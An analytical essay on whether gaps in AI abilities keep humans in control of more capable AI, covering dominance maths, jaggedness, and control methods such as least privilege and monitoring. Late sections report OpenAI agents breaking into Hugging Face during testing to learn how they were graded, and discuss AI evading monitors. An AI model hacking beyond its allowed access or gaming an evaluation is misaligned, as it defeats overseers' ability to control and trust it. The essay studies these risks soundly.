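# Can abilities that AI lacks keep humans in control of more capable AI?

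## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is better than people at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. Some writers conclude from this that people will stay in control even of AI that is more capable than they are overall. They reason that no machine will be better at everything, or that AI will keep needing people to do things that only people can do. Others reply that an agent can lose control to a rival that it still outperforms at many tasks.

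Two reports from the autumn of 2026 show how uneven AI abilities are. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A few weeks earlier, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University had pointed out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot system could reliably do the laundry from the basket to the ironing board. If a single AI system could prove theorems and write software but could not reliably do laundry,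 would that inability give people any control over it?

In this question, "more capable" means ahead of humans on most abilities. The answer would be settled by definition if the phrase meant ahead on every ability, because AI would then lack none, or if it meant more powerful, because humans would already have lost control.

The question matters in late 2026 because AI has come close to this condition in work done at a computer but is nowhere near it in work done by hand. Newman (2026) observes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all the visible progress is in activities that can take place inside a computer, and robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT. The robot maker Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots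 into factory pilots and home trials*). Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) tested three planning systems on long household tasks in simulation, and the best succeeded 45.3% of the time (*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*). Whether AI is already ahead on "most" abilities depends on how many of the listed abilities involve working by hand.

### The terms

A *capability profile* lists how well a person, group or AI system does at each of many abilities. One profile *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. If a chef is better than an amateur cook at both cooking and chess, the chef's profile dominates on a list of those two abilities. If the list also includes swimming, and the amateur cook is the better swimmer, neither profile dominates the other. *Non-overlapping abilities* are those at which people are better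 than AI, or which AI lacks.

So dominance depends on the list, and the lists vary greatly in length. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares several. Theories of human cognition use ten to twenty broad categories, an American catalogue of occupations has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. AI could dominate people on the shortest list long before it did so on the longest, and people will very likely keep a lead in at least one of the 14,000 skills for a good while. The prediction that AI will not dominate people is therefore easy to get right, and it gets easier as the list gets longer, but the leads that keep it true may matter less and less.

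*Jaggedness* is unevenness in an AI system's abilities when measured against the human pattern. Morris and colleagues give it a formula. For each task i they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They cap extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3, so that one freakish result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of these z-scores across all N tasks:

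J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

The worked example compares two Google models with humans on competition mathematics (where the humans were experts) and visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, which gives J = 0.91.

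Both numbers in the second pair are positive, so the newer model dominates the average person on this short list, but it is still jagged. A system that trails people by the same margin on every task has a jaggedness of zero. Morris and colleagues expect the frontier of AI to stay jagged, and that could happen even if people don't stay ahead on any task. Beating the average person also doesn't mean beating people in general. If scores on the puzzles follow a normal distribution, about a third of people would still do better than Gemini 3 Pro.

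*Complementarity* is when people and AI together do better than either does alone. The home robot NEO, made by 1X, is a small example. Salvador describes how owners can schedule a human expert to supervise the robot remotely when a chore is unfamiliar or complicated. The robot might fail at the chore alone, and the remote expert could not do it without the robot. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a bigger example, but we would need to know what Claude could have done without Alpöge to tell.

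The remaining term is *control*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing about losing control never establishes what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and breaks this into four requirements. In its example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry despite a splendid harvest. The definition excludes outcomes that come from luck, such as winning the lottery, and outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. Control in this sense always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. A company's board can have it while the staff do not, and a person can lose it over small things but keep it over large ones.

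Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems themselves, as long as people can still get what they care about. This exception is hard to apply to AI more capable than people, because people cannot reliably achieve a goal if an AI system can block it and nobody can correct or stop the system. In this report, control therefore includes the ability to correct or stop an AI system. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer steer, correct or stop AI systems on important matters, whether this happens suddenly or gradually.

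### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the argument for human control looks like this:

1. The gap premise: AI will not dominate people on every ability.
2. The need premise: either people need some of what only they can do in order to keep control, or AI needs it in order to gain power.
3. The permanence premise: this will stay true.

Therefore people keep control.

The conclusion does not follow from the gap premise alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a counterexample in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so people do not surpass them in every ability. But chimpanzees control very little of what happens to them, and Russell notes that they survive only because people allow it. Their memory does not protect them, because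 people can clear a forest without it.

The need premise is supposed to supply that missing link, but it does so only if the human ability is enough for control or people can really withhold it. If people need some special ability to keep AI in check, that ability is necessary for control but may be far from sufficient. A night watchman needs good eyesight, but good eyesight doesn't stop a gang. If instead AI needs people for some step on the way to power, that gives people leverage over AI only if they can refuse to take the step. A burglar who needs the bank manager's key may still get the vault open with a bribe, a lie or a threat.

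The permanence premise is also more demanding than it looks, because it requires humans to keep a lead in the particular ability that control depends on. People will probably keep a lead in something, but they could stay better than AI at ironing for a century and still lose the lead that control requires. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jagged profiles may be an artefact of the present moment, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself until no relative deficits remained. They lean the other way, partly because unevenness appears to be built into current architectures and ways of scaling them up, but the premise covers every system anyone will build. Without the permanence premise, the argument still supports human control for as long as the gap lasts, which is valuable. Anyone who defends this weaker claim should also explain what people should do with that time.

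### Three versions of the argument

People who say that AI's weaknesses will protect us may mean quite different things, and an objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

Some mean that minds cannot be ranked. Russell quotes Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired* magazine, who holds that intelligence has more than one dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". This version relies on the gap premise alone, and it supports that premise less than it seems to. If abilities vary along many dimensions, two profiles can be impossible to rank, as with the chef and the amateur who swims, but any given pair may still be rankable. Russell replies that a machine could exceed people on all the relevant dimensions, and it would then be smarter however one weighed them.

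Others mean that AI depends on people for steps it cannot do. Such a step is a *bottleneck* because the process cannot be completed without it and it limits the output. Small bottlenecks already exist in warehouses. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Stretch works autonomously only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Morris and colleagues suggest that the same could hold on a larger scale. They think a very jagged system may be a specialist that needs human help to carry out a complex plan across many domains, which arguably makes loss of control less likely than with a smoother system.

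This dependence version relies on the part of the need premise about AI gaining power. It also relies on the permanence premise, since a bottleneck lasts only until someone automates it. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts so swamped with fake evidence made by AI that judges can't do their job, and research journals swamped with fake submissions. People could lose control in this way even if AI could never gain power without human help.

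The remaining version of the argument is that people can use their special strengths to check AI. Morris and colleagues describe what they call the Golem Problem, in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow domain but too little common sense to operate safely, and pursues a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. A person with ordinary common sense could review such a system's plan and stop it. This version depends on the other part of the need premise, about keeping control, and again on permanence, because the check must keep working as the systems improve.

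Not every successful check supports this version. Williams reports that after Alpöge's announcement, a group of independent mathematicians verified the proof by running it through several Lean proof checkers. That is an excellent way to avoid having to trust an AI system, but software did the checking, and it used no ability that AI lacks. People may well keep control by such means, though gaps in AI's abilities would not be the reason.

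New evidence can affect each version of the argument differently. A robot that could do all the laundry would slightly weaken the dependence version but not the checking version. An AI system with excellent common sense would weaken the checking version and leave the dependence version unaffected. Neither would count against the view that minds cannot be ranked, as long as people stayed better at something.

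### Usefulness, safety and control

The argument's conclusion is that people keep control, but much of the evidence its supporters offer is about whether people stay useful or safe. People are useful when others gain from what they do, and safe when nothing is likely to do them serious harm. Being useful or safe does not guarantee control or follow from it.

Being useful, being in control and being safe are different things. The employee who brings Stretch to the container is useful, since no boxes move otherwise, but does not decide what the warehouse stores or whether the company buys more robots. A shareholder contributes no work but votes on who runs the firm. Chimpanzees in a well-guarded reserve are fairly safe but control neither the reserve nor the guards. A government in full command of its army can still send it into a ruinous war, and people fully in control of powerful AI could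 harm themselves in a similar way.

The shift from usefulness to control is the easiest one to miss. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that very jagged AI will tend to complement human labour, because people will have a comparative advantage where AI is weak. *Comparative advantage* means giving up less other work to do a task than someone else would, even when worse at it in absolute terms. People could have a comparative advantage over an AI system that was better at every task, so they might stay useful even if the gap premise failed. This makes continued employment poor evidence for both the argument and human control. Getting from "AI will need workers" to "workers will decide" also requires that workers could refuse together, because a company can replace a single remote operator who refuses to help a robot.

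Safety can hide a loss of control in the same way. Chin and colleagues summarise work by the philosopher Adam Bales on how AI might disempower people. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people, and in *incapacitation* they undermine people's power to get what they want. Bales also describes *disenfranchisement*, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, which could happen even if people are safe, well fed and in work.

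## The view that no mind is simply smarter than another

Kevin Kelly argues against ranking minds in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He was answering people who expect AI to become so much smarter than humans that it takes all the jobs and resources and humanity dies out. He thinks they treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that engineers can keep turning up.

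Kelly argues that no living species stands higher than another, because all of them have the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind them. People used to rank fish below mammals and mammals below humans. He thinks ranking minds by intelligence is just as mistaken, since no known measure puts a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order. By his account, a squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns. No person could do that, though squirrels are dim in other respects.

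He then denies that people have general-purpose minds. He argues that human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and occupies only a corner of the space of possible minds. He doesn't expect anyone to build a general-purpose mind either, because every design makes trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably and none very well, and he expects the same of a mind meant to do everything. He concludes that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". He cites physical machines as a precedent. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats the average person at everything.

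Kelly's last argument is against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. He argues that nobody, however clever, can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which can go no faster than the processes in the cells. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out. Kelly applies this to AI research too, since inventing a better mind also takes trial and error.

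This argument is good for biology but much weaker for mathematics. Alpöge and Claude needed no laboratory for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reports, and a programmer can often test new software in seconds. If experiments slow AI down, they do so least in work done at a computer, where AI is already strongest.

Kelly grants that he could be wrong and that the chance of an AI takeover is greater than zero. He also agrees that people should engineer friendly AI. But he claims that a takeover, like an asteroid strike, is unlikely, and that the possibility should not govern policy.

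### Kinds of intelligence

In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy reaches a similar view by looking at actual machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move a piece on a physical board, and Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not drive a car. Bundy expects these gaps to shrink but never disappear, because copying every human ability would be very expensive and cheaper designs do the useful work. He borrows an analogy from Maggie Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who compares this to how engineers achieved flight without building an accurate bird.

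Bundy's title is more reassuring than his argument. He worries that people will mistake stupid machines for clever ones. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, too quickly for a human to make the decision. Early-warning systems had already raised false alarms over a moonrise and a flock of geese, and people had been there to call off any retaliation. This supports keeping a person in charge of the machine, but Bundy assumes that the person can overrule it and does not try to show that this will always be true.

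Bundy takes his picture of intelligence from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who was writing about "the space of possible minds" by 1984 (Yampolskiy, *The Universe of Minds*, 2014). Sloman describes a space of possible designs and a space of niches, which are sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), he says that a comparison of designs can be more like a good consumer report, which sets out strengths and weaknesses for different uses, and need not produce a number or a single ranking from best to worst.

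That comparison is helpful, but it does not support Kelly's conclusion. Consumer reviewers may decline to name the best car and still identify which cars can tow a caravan. Similarly, two minds may have no overall ranking even though one is plainly better at getting and keeping control.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept the many-dimensional picture. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. Someone could list all the types of task, weight them and compute a single score, such as 3.56, but another set of weights would be about as plausible and give a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and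 subhuman abilities in patterns that people are not used to.

If intelligence has many dimensions, a bizarre mistake is weak evidence about a system's overall ability. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but it would have to be far below us only if intelligence were a single quantity. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human and AI architectures differ. But anyone who takes comfort from AI's silly errors is assuming a single scale of intelligence, which Kelly rejects.

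### How rare dominance is

The claim that minds have no ranking can be stated precisely: capability profiles are only partially ordered, meaning that in some pairs of minds, each is better than the other at something. This leaves open how often we should expect one mind to be at least as good as another at everything and better at something.

Take two profiles covering d abilities. Suppose that neither has an overall advantage and that the abilities are independent, so that a lead in one says nothing about the others. The first profile then leads on each ability with probability 1/2, like a coin landing heads, and it leads on all of them with probability

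P = (1/2)ᵈ = 1/2ᵈ

This chance is 1 in 4 for two abilities and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The chance that *either* profile dominates the other is twice as large, or 1/2ᵈ⁻¹ for d abilities. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives* (2021), a paper on optimisation, gives this second formula.

Dominance becomes rare even in a huge population. Among n people there are about n² ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs in which the first person dominates the second is about n²/2ᵈ. This falls below one when d is more than 2 log₂ n. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) proves that this is the threshold beyond which almost every random profile is undominated. For eight billion people it comes to about 66 abilities. With 70 independent abilities, probably nobody on Earth would dominate anybody else, and that includes dictators and their prisoners.

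Suppose AI has a large advantage and leads on each ability independently with probability 0.95. The probability that it leads on all d abilities is then 0.95ᵈ, which is about 0.60 for 10 abilities and 0.08 for 50. With 50 abilities, AI would lead on 47 or 48 on average, but people would still have a 92% chance of leading on at least one. AI would need a probability of 0.986 on each ability to have an even chance of leading on all 50. Kelly could therefore be right that no machine will do everything better, even if AI is far ahead on almost everything.

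*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves an extreme version of this result in the theory of ideal agents. Every policy (rule for choosing actions), even doing nothing, is undominated across the environments that a computer program could produce. This means that no rival policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. If a rival ever acts differently from yours, some environment rewards your action forever and punishes the rival's forever, so the rival does worse there.

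One could still try to rank agents by a single score, giving each environment a weight and adding up the weighted results, as a well-known formal measure of intelligence does. But Leike and Hutter also show that the score depends heavily on the weights, and that under some weightings a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest possible score. They consider such weightings unnatural, but have no agreed natural one to offer instead. This supports Kelly's complaint about single scores. Being undominated is not worth much either, since even an agent that does nothing qualifies.

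### Do abilities rise together?

The calculation assumed that abilities are independent, but people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a *general factor*, a common influence on performance across the tests. If something similar holds for the gaps between AI and people, the probability of dominance is far higher than 1/2ᵈ.

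Suppose, for example, that the gaps follow a normal distribution and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. We can produce such gaps by drawing one random number for each of the d abilities and subtracting the same extra random number from all of them. Every gap is positive only if the extra number is the smallest of the d + 1 draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(d + 1). For ten abilities that is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the gaps were independent.

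The table gives the chance of dominance with and without this correlation. The last row uses the 232 work activities in the American catalogue of occupations.

| Abilities | No overall advantage, independent | No overall advantage, correlation 0.5 | AI leads each with probability 0.95, independent | AI leads each with probability 0.95, correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
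| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 51 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 232 | about 1 in 10⁷⁰ | 1 in 233 | 0.000007 | 0.33 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation for AI, but the results are very sensitive to it. With 232 abilities and a 95% chance of leading on each, raising the correlation from zero to 0.5 raises the chance of complete dominance from practically zero to one in three.

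The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a reason to doubt that AI abilities will rise together. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. A child who can add up kiwis is much less likely than these models to subtract the small ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that an IQ score is a poor guide to an AI system's other abilities, because any link between the two is a fact about humans.

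There is also reason to expect some correlation between abilities, because a model's abilities all come from the same training and a better training run can improve many of them at once. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, beat its predecessor at both competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Newer systems can be better at nearly everything while each still has odd weaknesses. If so, the true chance of dominance lies between the independent and correlated columns, and these weaknesses will keep it lower than a general factor alone would suggest.

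### Trade-offs and today's general models

For Kelly's argument to work, a mind without gaps in its abilities must be impossible, not just rare. He says it is impossible because a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. The most developed recent version of this claim is in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

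They start from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They add that a system has finite energy, so the more tasks it spreads that energy over, the less it has for each. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They doubt that an AI system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

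The theorem gives people limited protection because it does not rule out a machine that beats them at everything they do. It covers every possible problem, including endless ones that no person will ever care about, and it applies to human brains as well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related objection when he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it makes it easier for a machine to cover all the problems people can handle.

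The argument from limited resources is sounder, but it compares a generalist with a specialist that has the same resources. The comparison that matters for human control is between the generalist and people. An Olympic decathlete loses to the best specialist in most events but still beats the average person in all ten. Human specialists are harder to beat than average people, but they too have limited resources, since each has only one brain and a working lifetime.

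General models already count against the strong form of Kelly's claim. Bundy's examples could each do only one thing, but Mitchell describes language models that hold conversations, write essays and produce complex code. AI systems have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claude, a general model, then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls the most famous problem in mathematics. A specialist system built with the same resources might have done it sooner, so the trade-off may well be real, but it has not kept general models below the best human specialists.

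Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a general system can match specialists if it specialises internally, for example by routing each task to a different part of the model. Models that do this exist, and each is a single system from the outside. Although the researchers reject the idea of general intelligence, they want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. That goal is even less comforting, because people would have no lasting lead over such a machine.

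A further weakness of Kelly's claim is that "no one entity" doesn't rule out a group. On tasks that one member can do alone, a group does as well as its best member. Ten narrow machines, each better than people at a different one of ten abilities, would together beat people on all ten, although none would come close by itself. Kelly makes a similar point about physical machines when he concedes that, as a class, they beat people. Bundy also expects coalitions of narrow systems, with people orchestrating them and stepping in when a system meets a problem it can't handle. That would keep people in charge for as long as they were needed as orchestrators, but AI might learn to orchestrate too.

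### From no ranking to no danger

Even if all these objections fail and people are always better than AI at something, to stay in control they need to be better at the abilities that control depends on. Russell's chimpanzees are not better than humans at those abilities.

The earlier numbers give an idea of how much this requirement adds. Suppose AI leads on each of 50 independent abilities with probability 0.95, and 5 of the 50 matter for control. People then have a 92% chance of leading on at least one of the 50, but only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of leading on at least one of the five, and one lead may not be enough. These figures assume that human leads fall at random. Someone who thinks people will stay ahead on exactly the abilities that matter for control could reject the figures, but would have to explain why, and the fact that minds differ in many dimensions doesn't explain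 it.

Recent writers who share Kelly's view of intelligence do not conclude from it that humans will stay in control. Mitchell concludes that researchers need far better ways to evaluate AI, and that society has to find a way to decide collectively what AI should be used for. She calls the second problem more formidable and does not say that jaggedness will solve it.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is more confident. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026, he likens intelligence to beauty or virtue and calls comparing machines with people a fool's errand. But his confidence about control comes from a separate claim, that computers have no intentions or goals beyond their instructions. If so, even an AI system that surpassed people in every ability would do nothing until instructed, but if he is wrong about this, the difficulty of measuring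 intelligence will not help people stay in control.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls artificial general intelligence an "unscientific myth" in the abstract of his *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He attributes the myth to three fallacies: believing that generality can be limitless, attributing desires to machines, and assuming that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. He gives two reasons for optimism about control in the university's account of his work, published by Neuroscience News as *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*. Computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong, and a data centre could not escape human control without its own power supply and robots to act for it. The first reason assumes that people can correct AI, which is part of what control means. The second is a claim about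 what AI needs from people, and it could be true even if minds could be ranked perfectly.

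## The view that AI cannot act at scale without people

Mueller's remark about data centres is a narrow example of the dependence version of the argument, which holds that AI needs people for steps it cannot take itself. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make a much broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI mostly needs people to adopt it. Someone has to build a product around a model, connect it to real accounts and machines, and change how an office or a hospital works so that the product is useful.

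Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of games against itself to learn to play chess better than any human, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

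They call this their median expectation and decline to predict what comes after it. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission in a case for human control because an army is better placed than most organisations to take control by force.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates a system's capability, meaning what it can do, with its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Human biology has hardly changed since our ancestors lived without technology, but modern people can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. So people's power comes more from what they have built, including AI, than from their brains.

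In this causal chain, growing capability may lead to AI systems with more power, which may lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence usually give up on breaking the first link and work on the second through alignment research, which tries to make powerful systems act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the first link by keeping capable systems from gaining much power.

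Their view hardly needs the gap premise. An accountant may be the cleverest person in the company and still be unable to move its money without the bank password. This limit on access could protect the company even if the accountant were better than everyone else at everything. But an accountant who is good enough at guessing passwords, or at talking colleagues into sharing them, can get round it. Whether people can break the first link therefore depends on how good AI becomes at a few specific skills, such as hacking and persuasion.

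In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI. The exceptions are tasks that demand great speed, such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect AI to far outperform people at few other tasks, because people already perform close to the limit that chance allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions are testable.

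A critical reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that people with AI outperform AI alone by definition, since any improvement in the AI also benefits the person using it. It adds that speed does not explain the gap in protein structure prediction, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90%. The first objection seems only partly right, but it exposes an assumption.

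People who use AI are ahead only if that AI works for them, so the comparison assumes some of the control it is meant to explain.

The reply also says that both predictions are already failing, but this is too strong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute figures it cites, language models forecast better than the median member of the public but trail the best human forecasters by about 20%, and a straight-line projection has them catching up by mid-2027. That trend counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, but matching the best forecasters would not mean outperforming them. On persuasion, the reply cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction was about persuading them to act against their own interests.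 The reply also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are much closer to the prediction, but they don't show whether AI is better at such persuasion than a trained person.

### Control without checking every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about control focus too much on two extremes. One is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action. They expect that person to end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful rival. They list many methods between these extremes, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering.

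Suppose a company lets an AI system pay its suppliers. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the system can access only the supplier account, not the payroll. Auditors test it on old invoices before it starts and every few months afterward. Monitoring software alerts an employee when a payment looks odd. A circuit breaker halts all payments once the daily total passes a set amount, and a fail-safe keeps the money in place if the system malfunctions. The company can also delay each transfer by a day so that someone can cancel it.

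These methods can work even if no employee is better than the AI system at paying invoices or has any ability that AI lacks. But they work only if the system can't get around them and the company makes the effort to use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They point to factories, where people once did the manual labour and now largely monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want, which is already a surprisingly big part of commissioning software. As an example of work that will remain after a job's main task is automated, they cite Karen Levy's research on truck drivers, who also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold and deal with paperwork. Much of that work makes drivers useful without giving them any control over the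 AI system. Someone who secures the cargo, for example, may have no way to stop the truck.

On this view, companies will keep people in these roles mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a product than those of a car crash.

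Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that companies will always be tempted to remove the people who stand between one AI system and the next, but they expect the risk of doing so to act as a natural check. This looks like the weakest part of their case, because as AI makes fewer errors, a supervisor saves the company less money, and at some point the salary costs more than the errors. A rare failure could still be catastrophic for everyone else, but the company would bear only part of the harm. Regulation could change the company's incentives, and they want it to.

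### What they hold now

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system could not remove those limits by improving its own design.

The following summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents and had not deployed them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also accept that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, since known control methods would have prevented the attack.

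Kapoor and Narayanan's third admission is that they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. Unevenness lets one dangerous ability become much stronger than the rest, although people usually cite it as a reason for comfort. Kapoor and Narayanan now single out hacking as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously. In hacking, at least, AI's dependence on people no longer offers much protection.

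They have kept the framework. They still think an extra dollar does more good spent on control than on alignment, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. They also take some comfort that these agents were noticed while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is fair evidence that warnings can come early, but weaker evidence that they always will, because we would not hear about agents that hide well.

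By November, Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They then ask how to make drug testing faster, because they think analysis should start from a bottleneck.

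That is a sensible attitude to medicine, and it also shows why such bottlenecks are an unreliable way to control AI. People want the benefits that a bottleneck delays, so they work to remove it. Slow adoption also restrains only the uses of AI that require organisations to change how they work. A hospital must retrain its staff before it can use a new system, but an AI agent can break into a server without any such change.

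They hold the permanence premise conditionally. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that prospect seriously but is not very worried about it. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason for this, which is that they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is the right way to find out how long the gap lasts.

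### Specialists with gaps

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a very jagged system may be a specialist that needs human help, which, if true, would support the dependence version. They reason that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A system that lacks one of these must turn to people, who then have a chance to see what it is doing. Morris and colleagues advise monitoring a system's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, since improvement in the weakest may mean that the system is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

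They worry about the opposite case too, the Golem Problem, in which a system has superhuman skill in one domain but no common sense. They also warn that a sudden jump in the ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before defenders catch up.

Both hypotheses could be true, because they concern different kinds of harm. Gaps in ability should make a long plan across many domains less likely to succeed, but they do not prevent a harm that takes only one skill, and a lack of common sense could make such a harm more likely. Morris and colleagues call for empirical research on how jaggedness relates to real risks but report none of their own. A useful study would compare systems with similar average ability but different degrees of unevenness. It would also record where each system's gaps are, because a single jaggedness index does not include that information. In the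 attack on Hugging Face, which is only one case, the agents' clumsiness at hiding did not stop the break-in.

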